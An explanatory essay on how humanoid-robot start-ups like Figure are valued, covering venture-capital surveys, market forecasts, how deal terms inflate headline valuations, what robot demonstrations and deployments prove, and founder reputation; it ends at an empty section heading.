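Between November 2015 and March 2016, Gornall, Strebulaev and two other economists surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. This is the survey in which nine in ten thought unicorns were overvalued. When setting a valuation, 46% of the firms gave most weight to the exit they expected and 29% to the valuations of comparable companies. Those who set a required annual return used 31% on average, about the rate in the Figure calculation.

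Many investors do less calculation than the textbook method requires. A fifth of the firms don't forecast a company's cash flows, and 44% say they often make investment decisions on gut feeling. About half set the valuation using only the amount they will invest and the stake they want. For example, an investor who puts in $10 million for a 20% stake arrives at a post-money valuation of $50 million without forecasting sales or profits.

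This rule can't have produced Figure's price, because investors who put in $1 billion and wanted 20% would have valued the company at $5 billion. It is used by 63% of early-stage investors but only 29% of late-stage ones. Late-stage investors also accept lower returns, requiring 3.2 times their money on average, compared with 7.5 times for early-stage investors. If Figure's investors keep 70% of their stake, they could earn 3.2 times their money with an exit at about $180 billion, half of what the 30% calculation requires.

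The investors in the survey seem realistic about forecasts. They report that only 28% of their companies meet their projections. When choosing investments, 56% call valuation an important factor, but only 1% call it the most important. This fits a business in which a few investments produce most of the returns.

However, the survey is a poor guide to the largest robotics rounds. It is ten years old, and the median firm's fund held $120 million, far too little to lead a billion-dollar round. It also left out corporate investors, several of which, including Nvidia and Salesforce, backed Figure's 2025 round.

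### How reliable are the market forecasts?

Estimating a humanoid company's exit value requires a forecast of the market, and those forecasts have changed about as sharply as the valuations. Goldman Sachs first forecast humanoid sales of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years, or $154 billion by 2035 if every technical and social obstacle disappeared. Goldman Sachs (2024) raised the main forecast for 2035 to $38 billion. The 2026 figure is $138 billion, so the main forecast has grown 23-fold in a few years and is now close to the original best case.

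Some of this reflects real progress in AI, but in 2024 Goldman also cited faster-than-expected investment in the sector as a reason for its optimism. Higher forecasts can lead investors to pay more, which can in turn help raise forecasts again, even without any new customers.

The long-range forecasts have even less support. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, estimated the potential of robotics by multiplying the world's 4 billion workers by $10,000 each, which gives $40 trillion, as Maliarenko recounts. Using $5,000 instead would halve the estimate. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* projects annual humanoid sales of $5 trillion by 2050, with more than a billion robots in use. By May 2026, the bank's figure was $7.5 trillion for about the same number of robots, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). *Physical AI,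 part 2* (Huskey and Cook, 2026) cites Bank of America's projection of three billion humanoids by 2060.

Such distant markets should add little to a price today. An investor who requires a 30% annual return should pay less than $2 billion now for $1 trillion in 2050. Jonas expects adoption to be fairly slow until the mid-2030s, when many of today's venture funds will be closing. Those funds can still profit from the 2050 market, but only by selling their stakes in the early 2030s to somebody who will pay for it in advance.

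Forecasts can also be too low. In June 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of humanoid sales in China that year for the second time, doubling it to 50,000 (Popa, 2026, *China humanoid robot forecast doubles to 50,000*). The banks also agree fairly well about the next few years. For 2030, Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoids worldwide (Fortune, 2026), and Goldman expects 890,000. A sceptic who relied on Goldman's first forecast would have missed most of the growth analysts now expect.

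Investors can't work out what one company is worth from a market forecast alone, even a correct one. Bank of America counted more than 50 companies building humanoids in January 2026. If 50 companies split Goldman's 2035 market equally, each would have sales of less than $3 billion. One company may well take a much larger share, but investors backing different companies can't all be right that theirs will. Morgan Stanley itself has warned of excessive competition and, in the long run, too many factories.

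### Comparing one start-up with another

Investors can avoid long forecasts by looking at what others paid for a similar company, but it is hard to choose what to compare. Robot counts, for example, don't help much. Figure is valued at about $39 million for each current-model robot it had built by November 2026, and Agile Robots at about $4.3 million for each humanoid it planned to make that year. At Figure's ratio, Agile Robots would be worth $78 billion instead of $8.5 billion, and at Agile's ratio, Figure would be worth a little over $4 billion.

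Pricing a start-up by comparison also repeats any errors in the other companies' valuations. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the reported valuations of 135 American unicorns were on average 50% above fair value, because the newest shares carried special protections. An investor who prices a start-up to match such a company will overpay by a similar amount, unless the new shares have equally good terms. Investors then use the new price as a comparison for the next deal.

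### Small changes in a small probability

Because investors have so little to compare, the price depends heavily on their estimate of the chance of success. The table below shows what Figure would be worth today if success meant a $1.5 trillion exit in seven years, assuming the same 15% return and 70% retained share as before.

| Chance of success | Post-money valuation today |
|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion |
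| 5% | $20 billion |
| 10% | $39 billion |
| 20% | $79 billion |

On these assumptions, Figure's $2.6 billion valuation in February 2024 corresponds to about a 0.7% chance of success. If investors raised their estimate of that chance to 10%, it would explain the entire rise to $39 billion, even with no change in the payoff from success.

Both numbers may have been reasonable when investors agreed to them. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) argues that it is nearly impossible to know a new technology company's potential without making a series of investments in it. Nobody has a track record of distinguishing a 5% chance of building a trillion-dollar robot company from a 10% chance, and that difference changes Figure's valuation by about $20 billion.

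## How do the terms of a deal inflate the headline valuation?

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up, which then announces a post-money valuation of $1 billion. If the company is sold, the investor can collect a liquidation preference of $100 million or convert to common shares and take 10% of the price. The company is equally likely to sell for $1.5 billion or $50 million. The investor would convert at the higher price and get $150 million, but would use the preference at the lower price and take the whole $50 million.

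The investor gets $100 million on average, so the price was fair, ignoring interest. But the company is worth only $775 million on average, so the $1 billion headline is 29% too high, even though nobody has misjudged the company's prospects. It is too high because it is calculated as if the other 90% of the shares, which carry no such right, were each worth as much as the investor's.

### How the model works

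Gornall and Strebulaev did this calculation for real contracts at Square and other unicorns. They used a contingent-claims model, a technique from stock option pricing that values a share based on what its owner would receive in each possible future.

The model starts from the price the newest investors paid and assumes that it was fair for the shares they got. It then lets the company's value rise and fall at random, about as sharply as venture investments have in the past. The company exits after four years on average, through a listing or a sale, and listings are more likely for more valuable companies. For each possible exit, the model works out what every class of share would receive, and which owners would do better by converting. In the simplest case, investors who put in an amount I at a post-money valuation P receive, when the company sells for X,

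payoff = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and the smaller of I and X.

The last step is to find the current company value at which the newest investors' average payoff, discounted for time, equals what they paid. Gornall and Strebulaev call this the fair value.

The contract terms come from certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out the rights of each share class. Lawyers and law students read these filings for the study's 135 unicorns, which had an average of eight share classes.

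### What each protection adds

The table below shows the model's results for an imaginary company that has already raised $50 million and now raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation. Each row after the first adds one protection to the standard terms.

| Terms for the newest investors | What they get | Modelled value of company | Headline too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preferred shares | Their money back before common shareholders, alongside earlier investors | $771 million | 30% |
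| Seniority | Their money back before earlier investors too | $736 million | 36% |
| Participation | Their money back, then a share of what remains | $652 million | 53% |
| Veto over a cheap listing | The right to keep their preferred shares if the company lists below the price they paid | $646 million | 55% |
| Guaranteed return at listing | Extra shares if the listing price is lower, until they break even | $639 million | 56% |
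| Double liquidation preference | Twice their money back in a sale or closure | $514 million | 94% |

The veto matters because preferred shares normally convert into common shares automatically when a company lists, and so lose their protections. A company may struggle to list while some investors keep their preferred shares, so those investors can block a listing they dislike.

The standard terms already inflate the headline valuation by 30%. About a quarter of that comes from a separate error, counting stock options the company has set aside for employees but not yet issued.

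A company can therefore raise its headline valuation by offering new investors better terms. One that is worth $514 million can announce a valuation of $1 billion by promising new investors twice their money back. In 2016, the private-jet company JetSmarter promised new investors 25% more shares unless its valuation doubled within two years, which raised the headline valuation by about 25%.

A smaller investment also inflates the headline valuation more. On standard terms, the headline is 14% too high if the new investors put in $400 million and 44% too high if they put in $10 million. A small claim that is paid first is very likely to be paid in full, so its owners can afford to pay more per share. This is another reason to be careful with valuations based on the sale of a few percent of a company.

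### How large is the overstatement?

In the published version of their study, Gornall and Strebulaev lowered their estimate of the average overstatement slightly, from 50% to 48%. Fourteen of the 135 companies had headline valuations more than double their fair value. Headline valuations overstated common shares even more, by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion and were no longer unicorns.

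Individual companies differ widely from the average. Uber's valuation of $68 billion in 2016 was only 12% too high, because its newest investors had few special rights. Square's overvaluation was near the top of the range.

In October 2014, investors bought Square shares at $15.46 each, which gave the company a headline valuation of $6 billion. These investors would be paid first in any sale, and if Square listed, they would get at least $18.56 worth of stock for each share, a gain of 20%. No other class of shares had both promises. The model estimates that if the new shares were worth $15.46, the previous round's shares were worth $7.17 and common shares $5.62. It values the whole company at $2.2 billion, so the headline valuation was 171% too high.

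Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, 42% below the 2014 price of $15.46. Its newest investors still made their gain because they received $93 million of extra shares. Around the time of the 2014 round, Square had also issued many options to buy common shares at $9.11. Employees who compared that with the 2014 price would have expected a profit of more than $6 a share, but the options weren't worth exercising at the listing price.

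Lynch (2017), in an article for Stanford's business school, points out that Square's value of $2.66 billion just before the listing was close to the model's $2.2 billion. The match is weaker than it looks because the $2.66 billion must leave out many of the shares and options behind the $6 billion headline. At the listing price of $9, all 388 million would be worth $3.5 billion. The $9 price was also 60% above the model's estimate for a common share a year earlier, though Square's business may have improved in between. It was still closer to that estimate than to $15.46.

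### When the headline rises and the company's value falls

SpaceX sold shares at $3.00 in March 2007 and at $3.88 in August 2008. Between those dates, the financial crisis began and the company's third test launch failed. Its headline valuation still rose 36%, slightly more than the share price did, because there were more shares.

SpaceX gave its 2008 investors much better terms, promising them twice their money back in a sale, ahead of every other shareholder. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's fair value had fallen by 67% and that the headline valuation was four times too high. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since it may have had no easier way to raise money in a crisis.

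In a tally of up rounds and down rounds, this one would have counted as a success. Official down-round rates probably miss some companies whose value has fallen, because a company in trouble can offer investors better terms instead of a lower price. The study found some evidence that this happens. By August 2017, 44 of its companies had gone public, been sold or closed. Among the fifth with the worst outcomes, the last headline valuation had been 79% too high on average, compared with 43% among the fifth with the best outcomes, though each group had only about nine companies.

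### Money promised in instalments

A headline can also include money that the company doesn't have yet. In June 2026, NEURA Robotics announced a raise of "up to $1.4 billion", but the full amount depends on milestones. The Next Web's *NEURA Robotics raises up to $1.4B in record robotics round* still ended with the claim that "the $1.4 billion is real".

MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, attributes Neura's $7 billion valuation to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. It reports that Neura declined to comment on the valuation or describe the milestones. If the $7 billion includes the full $1.4 billion investment, investors valued the company at $5.6 billion before any money arrived. At that share price, Neura would reach $7 billion only if it collected every instalment.

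Instalments can also raise the share price itself. Suppose a share is worth $6 today, and will be worth $9 if the company meets its milestone or $3 if it doesn't, with equal odds. Investors agree to buy one share now and, only if the company meets the milestone, another later at the same price. They would break even at $7 a share, because they lose $1 on the first share and half the time gain $2 on the second. Multiplying $7 by the total number of shares then gives a headline valuation that is 17% too high.

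This assumes that later instalments have the same price as the first, but Neura hasn't published its arrangement. A higher price for later instalments would shrink or remove the effect.

Instalments are common in drug development. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) reports them in 31.7% of the life sciences deals the law firm handled that quarter. A drug trial gives investors a fairly clear point at which to decide whether to pay the next instalment. A robotics milestone could be equally clear, such as a set number of robots working for paying customers, but it could also be a demonstration that the company stages itself.

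### How far can the model be trusted?

These protections have value even if they seldom pay out, just as fire insurance does even though most houses don't burn down. Venture capitalists can object that payouts are rare, and Gornall and Strebulaev agree that investors had rarely used the protections, but the model already weights each payout by its probability.

A better objection is that investors often lose their protections. When a company is desperate for cash, new investors can insist that the old ones convert to common shares. The study's main results don't account for this. Under the extreme assumption that forced conversion happens a quarter of the time, the median company's headline valuation is 28% too high instead of 37%. Investors who can veto a low-priced listing might also let it go ahead. If they always did, the figure would be 27%.

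The median overstatement fell most, to 23%, when Gornall and Strebulaev assumed that companies always choose between a sale and a listing in the interest of common shareholders. Changing the assumed volatility made little difference. The overstatement remained in each of these tests, but they changed one assumption at a time, and changing several together could reduce it further.

Tax valuations suggest a much larger gap. American start-ups have their common shares valued for tax purposes. eShares, which did such valuations, found that the latest preferred price was about 186% above the value of a common share at the median Series C company. These valuations have the opposite bias, because a low value reduces tax.

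The investors who negotiate a post-money valuation could also fairly say that it was only meant for working out who owns what percentage, but other people use it as a measure of value. EquityZen, a resale marketplace, advertised common shares in the shopping company Wish at $49, which it described as a 20.6% discount to the price recent investors had paid. It did not clearly mention that those investors had bought preferred shares. If Wish had sold itself for $750 million, the recent investors would have got their money back and EquityZen's customers would have got nothing.

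### Are today's terms clean?

By the usual measures, few American deals now give investors special protections. In the quarter of Figure's $39 billion round, 95% of deals had a liquidation preference of one times the money invested and 97% had no participation, according to Cooley's *Pay-to-Play Remains High at 10.1%; Invested Capital Increased for Late-Stage Rounds* (2025). A year later, the proportions were 97.5% and 98.1%, and AI companies accounted for 41% of the deals. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026 Report* (2026), which uses data from Carta, a company that keeps share records for start-ups, also found that such protections "remained rare".

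Seniority has also become less common. Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) covers deals on which the law firm advised. In those deals, new investors ranked ahead of earlier ones in 16% of rounds from Series B onwards in the first half of 2026, down from 30% in 2022. In 2010 they did so in half of rounds, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Private Company Financing Trends*. Investors competing to get into a popular company have little leverage to demand this protection.

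The law firms' figures offer limited reassurance, because the terms they track were nearly as rare among the unicorns in Gornall and Strebulaev's study. Only 8 of the 135 had promised their newest investors more than their money back in a sale, and only 17 had given them participation, yet their headline valuations were 48% too high on average. Much of that excess came from seniority, guaranteed returns at listing and vetoes, and the law firms' figures don't show how common such guarantees and vetoes are today.

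In the third quarter of 2026, a record 11.1% of Cooley's deals had a pay-to-play clause, which typically takes privileges away from existing investors who don't contribute to a later round. The clause protects whoever is funding the company at the time but makes older investors' protections less secure, so it may slightly reduce the overstatement in the headline valuation.

Terms also get tougher when prices fall. In 2025, new investors ranked ahead of earlier ones in 46% of Wilson Sonsini's down rounds but only 12% of its up rounds. A down round with such terms understates how far the company's value has fallen.

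American data are also a limited guide to robotics companies elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *2025 Global VC Terms Report* (2025) describes deals in Asia as more favourable to investors, with an emphasis in mainland China and Japan on protecting them against losses. A Chinese start-up's headline valuation may therefore exceed its fair value by more than an American start-up's does.

### Protective terms and over-optimism

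Figure hasn't announced the terms of its 2025 round. The company with the closest valuation in Gornall and Strebulaev's study is Airbnb, at $30 billion in 2016. Airbnb's actual terms made its headline valuation 15% too high. Gornall and Strebulaev calculate that it would have been 64% too high if the newest investors could have vetoed a low-priced listing. The same percentages would make Figure worth about $34 billion or $24 billion. Airbnb was a far more established business, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that one clause could change Figure's value by about $10 billion.

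Both numbers are right only if Figure's investors paid a fair price for their shares. If they were too optimistic about humanoid robots, the company is worth less than either. Overpaying is a separate problem from deal terms that inflate the headline valuation. Snap gave its newest investors no liquidation preference, so its headline was only 5% too high, but those investors could still have been badly wrong about its future.

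Deal terms also have too small an effect to explain the largest rises. Even if Figure's $2.6 billion headline valuation in 2024 was exactly right and its $39 billion headline valuation 19 months later was double its fair value, the fair value would still have risen 7.5-fold. That rise would have come from investors becoming much more confident about what its robots would eventually earn.

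## What does a demonstration prove?

A company with no sales can't point to its customers, so it mostly has to persuade investors with demonstrations, which show what a machine can do under conditions its maker chose. Even an honest demonstration can leave out most of what a buyer would want to know.

When a company publishes a video of its robot, it chooses the attempt, the room and the objects. It may have trained the robot in that same room with those same objects. It can speed up the footage, and viewers can't see what the robot cost or how many engineers were standing by. A person may be controlling the robot from out of shot. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a clip of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt, then added that it couldn't yet do this autonomously. Viewers spotted the operator's hand at the edge of the frame.

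Long live streams solve some of these problems, because a company can't pick the best take. In May 2026 Figure streamed its humanoids sorting packages for more than 80 hours without human intervention, according to Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). But Figure had not disclosed how often the robots put a parcel in the wrong place, and a warehouse needs robots that sort accurately as well as continuously.

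### One good take in five

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 56% of the time, which is the overall rate in Figure's own home tests. The company films five attempts and publishes the best one. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is

1 − 0.44^5 ≈ 98%.

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would produce a good clip practically every time, so the clip is almost no evidence of which of the two robots the company has. The table shows what an investor should believe after seeing different kinds of evidence, if the two robots seemed equally likely beforehand.

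| What the company shows | Chance with the 56% robot | Chance with the 99% robot | Investor's new estimate that the robot is the reliable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of five attempts, a success | 98% | Almost 100% | 50.4% |
| A single attempt, announced in advance, a success | 56% | 99% | 64% |
| All five attempts, every one a success | 5.5% | 95% | 95% |

The first and last rows involve the same amount of filming, but in the last row the company has to show all of the footage.

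A much less reliable robot can also produce a good clip if the company films enough attempts. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally hard. A company that chose the towel its robot handles best would need fewer takes.

If the test in the earlier option example were a video of the best of five attempts, passing it would raise a fair price only slightly, not tenfold.

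### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure published test results, which are much better evidence than a video clip. It had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026) to test its latest AI model, Helix 2.5, on three chores. The results below come from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's report.

| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials | Successes without pre-training |
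|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Making the bed | Pillows and duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |

Figure scored the trials fairly strictly, giving no credit for a partly finished chore and counting a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure says it collected no training data in these homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in its training data for the chores. In the results Figure calls "zero-shot", only the homes and objects were new to the robots. Figure had already trained them on all three chores elsewhere, with a separate version of the model for each.

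The last column shows the most convincing result. Both versions of the model had the same design and training on the chores, but only one was pre-trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Pre-training raised the overall success rate from 8% to 56%. An easy set of homes would have helped both versions, so it can't explain the gap. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that the evaluation was also blind.

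The test also shows that a short clip can mislead. If every toy is equally hard, a robot that clears all 14 toys 40% of the time must succeed with each toy about 94% of the time. Someone who watched it put away one toy would probably think it was nearly ready for sale. To clear the whole room 99% of the time, it would have to succeed with each toy about 99.93% of the time.

Two competitors criticized the results, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places. Sunday had reported that its system folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). Each attempt involved one garment, while each Figure trial involved four towels. Figure's 62% works out at about 89% per towel, by the same reasoning as for the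 toys. That is still below Sunday's rate, though folding shirts and folding towels are different tasks.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing a rival humanoid system, went further and argued that the results prove robots trained by imitation can't generalise at all, because generalising means working every time. That standard seems too strict. A robot that can make an unfamiliar bed two times out of three has learned something that carries over to new homes, even if few people would pay for it yet.

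The robot was also slow. In Figure's footage, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, and a person handed it the basket for the toys, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A writer at 极客公园 thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

Figure argues that more data will fix the failures. It trained the model on four amounts of Index data, and each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement. But a smaller prediction error doesn't necessarily reduce failed chores by the same proportion. The 44% failure rate would have to halve six times to fall below 1%.

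### Figure at BMW

A demonstration at a customer's factory should be more informative than one in a rented home, because the customer sets the task and sees the failures. Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the best-documented example involving a humanoid robot, although the two companies have described it quite differently.

In a 2024 trial at BMW's Spartanburg plant, a Figure 02 robot spent several weeks placing sheet-metal parts into fixtures that hold them for assembly, according to MarkLines' *BMW Spartanburg plant tests successful with Figure 02 humanoid robot*. BMW Group said it had learned what such robots need to fit into an existing production system, and that it and Figure would keep preparing the robot for future use.

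In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune that only one robot worked there at a time, and that it was practising outside production hours. Sometime in March the robot moved to live production, where it was still the only one and did the same task. BMW declined to comment on the discrepancy, and Figure did not respond to Fortune's questions.

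That February, investors were already discussing the $39.5 billion valuation, while the robot at BMW, Figure's best-known customer, was practising after hours. Large investors could have asked BMW about this, and may well have known. Everyone else had to rely on Adcock's posts until a reporter checked.

Figure's case got stronger later in the year. Its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment in which the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. So the robots did end up doing regular production work, even if Adcock's February claim was premature.

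The totals are modest, though. At 40 hours a week, 1,250 hours is about seven months of work for one person. The robots loaded an average of 72 parts an hour. At three parts per cycle, that is one cycle every 150 seconds, while BMW's task required a cycle time of 84 seconds. The robots may have spent much of the time waiting for the production line, so the average doesn't prove that they were too slow.

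Figure also gives its reliability targets, which were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human interventions during a shift. It doesn't give the rates it achieved, though it must have recorded them. It admits that the robot's forearm failed most often, and says it redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03.

BMW Group described the deployment as a successfully completed pilot. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure was back at Spartanburg with its Figure 03 robot and a new task. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them into a cart in the order workers will need them on the assembly line. BMW Group says this kind of job is common in car factories and could be expanded.

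The return is good news for Figure, because BMW had seen the first robot's failures firsthand and still wanted another project. An order for a hundred robots to do the original job would have been stronger evidence. BMW is also considering other suppliers and is testing a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon at its Leipzig plant, according to The Robot Report.

### Nikola and Magic Leap

In January 2018 Nikola, an American developer of electric and hydrogen trucks, published a video of its truck moving along a road. The truck couldn't drive under its own power, so Nikola had towed it to the top of a gentle slope and let it roll down.

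Nikola went public in June 2020 by merging with a SPAC at a valuation of about $3.3 billion. Within days its market value reached around $30 billion, although it had yet to sell a truck. In September Hindenburg Research, a short seller, published a report on how Nikola had made the video. Nikola replied that it had only ever described the truck as "in motion", and that its investors at the time, when it was still private, had known what the truck could do.

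Nikola's shares lost about half their value by the end of the month, and the founder, Trevor Milton, resigned. In 2022 a jury convicted him of fraud for misleading investors about the company's progress, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and President Trump pardoned Milton a month later.

The video had been online for more than two years before it hurt Nikola's share price. Hindenburg had a reason to investigate because it could profit if the shares fell, which nobody could have done in 2018, when the company was private. If Nikola's defence was true, its private investors had no reason to expose the video, because they already knew about the truck and would gain if others thought more highly of it.

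Magic Leap, a Florida company, was developing headsets that add computer images to the wearer's view. In March 2015 it published a video of an office worker fighting off robots that broke in through the walls, and presented it as a game its staff were playing. The Information reported in December 2016 that a special-effects company had made the video.

Magic Leap's valuation still rose after the report, from $4.5 billion in early 2016 to about $6 billion in its next round. Investors had better evidence than the video, because visitors to the company could try a working prototype, and many were impressed. But the prototype was about the size of a refrigerator, and Magic Leap couldn't fit everything the prototype did into a headset.

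Magic Leap's headset went on sale in August 2018 for $2,295 and reportedly sold about 6,000 units in its first six months. By 2021 the company was raising money at about $2 billion, a third of its earlier valuation. Its investors were more willing to overlook a fake video than poor sales.

### Does a good pitch predict a good company?

*Persuading Investors* (Hu and Ma, 2025) examines how investors usually respond to presentations, which two notorious cases can't show. It uses 1,139 videos that start-ups made when applying to five American accelerators, programmes that give young companies a small investment and some training. In the videos, which typically last about a minute, founders introduce themselves and their idea.

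Hu and Ma used software to give each pitch a single score for how positive and enthusiastic it was, based on facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words. The accelerators funded 12.3% of the start-ups in the top fifth by this score and 6.1% of those in the bottom fifth. The relationship hardly changed when Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education and work experience. Hu told UBC Sauder, his business school, that ten more seconds of smiling in a one-minute video was associated with a roughly 15% higher chance of investment.

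Hu and Ma tracked how many people funded start-ups employed, whether they raised more money and whether their websites still worked. Start-ups with more positive pitches did no better than the others, and on several measures they did worse. According to Hu and Ma, this is probably because investors lowered their standards for founders who came across well.

Hu and Ma also showed ten of the pitches to MBA students, who earned more if they invested well. The students preferred the more positive pitches. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of this effect to the students' mistaken belief that those companies were more likely to succeed, and the rest to simply liking positive pitches.

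The accelerators invested at most $150,000 in each company, and an investor putting $100 million into a robot maker presumably checks more carefully. The videos also showed founders talking, while robotics companies show machines at work. But in robotics too, experienced professional investors can respond strongly to something that doesn't predict success.

### What an honest demonstration does show

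The take-selection example slightly understates the value of demonstrations, because it compares a mediocre robot with a reliable one. Early investors often want to know whether a robot can do the task at all. A robot that can't fold a towel will fail in all five takes, so one genuine success shows that the robot can do it, even though the clip can't distinguish 56% from 99%.

The first successful demonstration of a task can justify a large rise in a company's valuation if many experts had thought the task impossible. Later videos of the same task should have much less effect, because the remaining uncertainty is about reliability and cost.

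Self-driving cars show that an impressive early demonstration can lead to a real product. In 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, alone through the streets of Austin in a car with no steering wheel. Google's self-driving project later became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. An investor who took the 2015 ride seriously would have been right about the technology but would have waited five years for the public service.

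Demonstrations are also easier to trust when the company publishes its failures. Figure could have released only the successful takes from its 30 homes, and most viewers would have thought more highly of the robot. Its competitors could criticise the 56% success rate only because Figure had disclosed it.

### Evidence from deployments

Deployment means repeated paid work for a customer, under the customer's conditions. It is better evidence than a demonstration, partly because rare failures take time to show up. If a line of robots needs help once every 27 hours on average, it still has a 5% chance of running for 80 hours without help.

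Formic, a Chicago company that rents robots to American factories, reports operating figures that would be useful to have from humanoid makers. *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's claim that its robots have worked more than 750,000 hours in live production, about 600 times Figure's total at BMW. Formic also says they run 99.6% of the time and that 97% of customers renew. Dina notes that The Next Web had not verified these figures. The robots do specific jobs such as stacking pallets, which is much easier than general-purpose work. Formic's chief executive, Saman Farid, says that building a capable robot and making it productive in a factory are "two very different challenges".

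The number of interventions per hour matters so much because people are expensive. A rough formula is

cost per task = (robot's cost per hour + helper's hourly wage × share of the hour spent helping) ÷ tasks per hour.

Suppose a robot rents for $12,000 a year and works 4,000 hours, or $3 an hour. It completes 24 tasks an hour, the average pace at BMW, and a helper earns $30 an hour. Each task costs 33 cents if the robot needs ten minutes of help an hour, and 96 cents if it needs 40 minutes. A person on the same wage who did the task every 84 seconds would cost 70 cents a task. Even if the robot were free, 40 minutes of help an hour would bring its cost to 83 cents a task, more than the person's.

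Companies seldom publish enough data to use this formula, but their customers can work out the result. Repeat orders at full price are therefore especially valuable evidence, because the customer has already seen the failures and paid for the helpers. Such orders deserve less weight when the customer is also a shareholder, as Toyota is in Walden and Schaeffler is in Humanoid, because a shareholder may gain more from a higher valuation than it loses on a few disappointing robots.

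## How much does a founder's reputation add to the price?

In May 2026 Hark, an American company developing an AI assistant and devices to run it on, raised more than $700 million at a post-money valuation of $6 billion. Hark had a well-known founder, Figure's Brett Adcock, but it was about half a year old and had not shipped a product, according to The Next Web's *Brett Adcock's AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation*.

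Investors may look closely at founders without paying more for famous ones, or pay more for famous founders who do no better than anyone else. So it helps to ask separately whether investors care who the founders are, whether they pay more for a known name, and whether known founders build better companies.

### Do investors care who the founders are?

*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) describes an experiment on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for investors. AngelList regularly emails investors about promising companies. Each email describes the business and can also include the founders' background, the company's traction (such as revenue or user growth) and its current investors. AngelList includes each of these only if it is impressive enough.

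For the experiment, AngelList randomly left out some of the qualifying items, so different investors read different emails about the same company. Over eight weeks in 2013, it sent 16,981 emails about 21 start-ups to 4,494 investors.

In the experiment, investors who opened an email clicked through to the company's profile 16.5% of the time. Information about the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. Information about traction raised it by 1.6 points and information about current investors by 1.0 point, but neither effect was statistically significant. The estimated effect of traction was not much smaller than that of founders, so the experiment is better evidence that founders matter than that traction doesn't.

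Investors who had never backed a start-up responded to all three items, while experienced ones responded only to the founders. This may be because experienced investors know what predicts success, or because beginners are less sure of their ability to judge people. Investors who knew the start-up's industry responded to the founders as strongly as other investors did, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They could judge the idea for themselves, so Bernstein infers that they cared about who would carry it out.

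The experiment also shows how easily other research on founders, most of which is not experimental, could exaggerate their importance. In the emails that AngelList would have sent anyway, showing the founders' background was associated with a click rate 4.6 percentage points higher, about twice the effect in the randomised emails. Good founders tend to have good ideas too, and a simple comparison attributes the effect of both to the founders.

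The experiment didn't test fame, though. Founders qualified if they had, for example, studied at Stanford or worked at Google, and the typical start-up was trying to raise only $1.3 million. The experiment also measured clicks, not what investors would pay.

### Higher prices and better terms

Studies of valuations find that founders with a track record get higher prices. Hsu (2007) found that venture capitalists tend to agree to higher pre-money valuations when the founders are experienced. In a study of hundreds of financings, Hall (2008) found that chief executives who had been through a stock-market listing got higher valuations in later rounds. But experience alone may not be enough, since Nahata (2019), in *Success is good but failure is not so bad either*, found higher valuations only for founders whose earlier companies had succeeded.

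People who have started a company before also get better terms, even if their first company failed. Nahata found that these serial founders and other insiders keep more control of the board and give up less of the company, and that serial founders more often stay on as chief executive. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) had already found that investors give serial founders more of the money upfront and more favourable liquidation rights.

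These terms mean that headline valuations can understate the premium for a known founder. Suppose two companies each announce a $1 billion valuation. The first-time founder of one had to give investors participation, which in Gornall and Strebulaev's example puts the company's fair value at $652 million. The famous founder of the other gave them only standard preferred shares, for a fair value of $771 million. Investors have therefore valued the famous founder's company 18% more highly.

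### Do successful founders succeed again?

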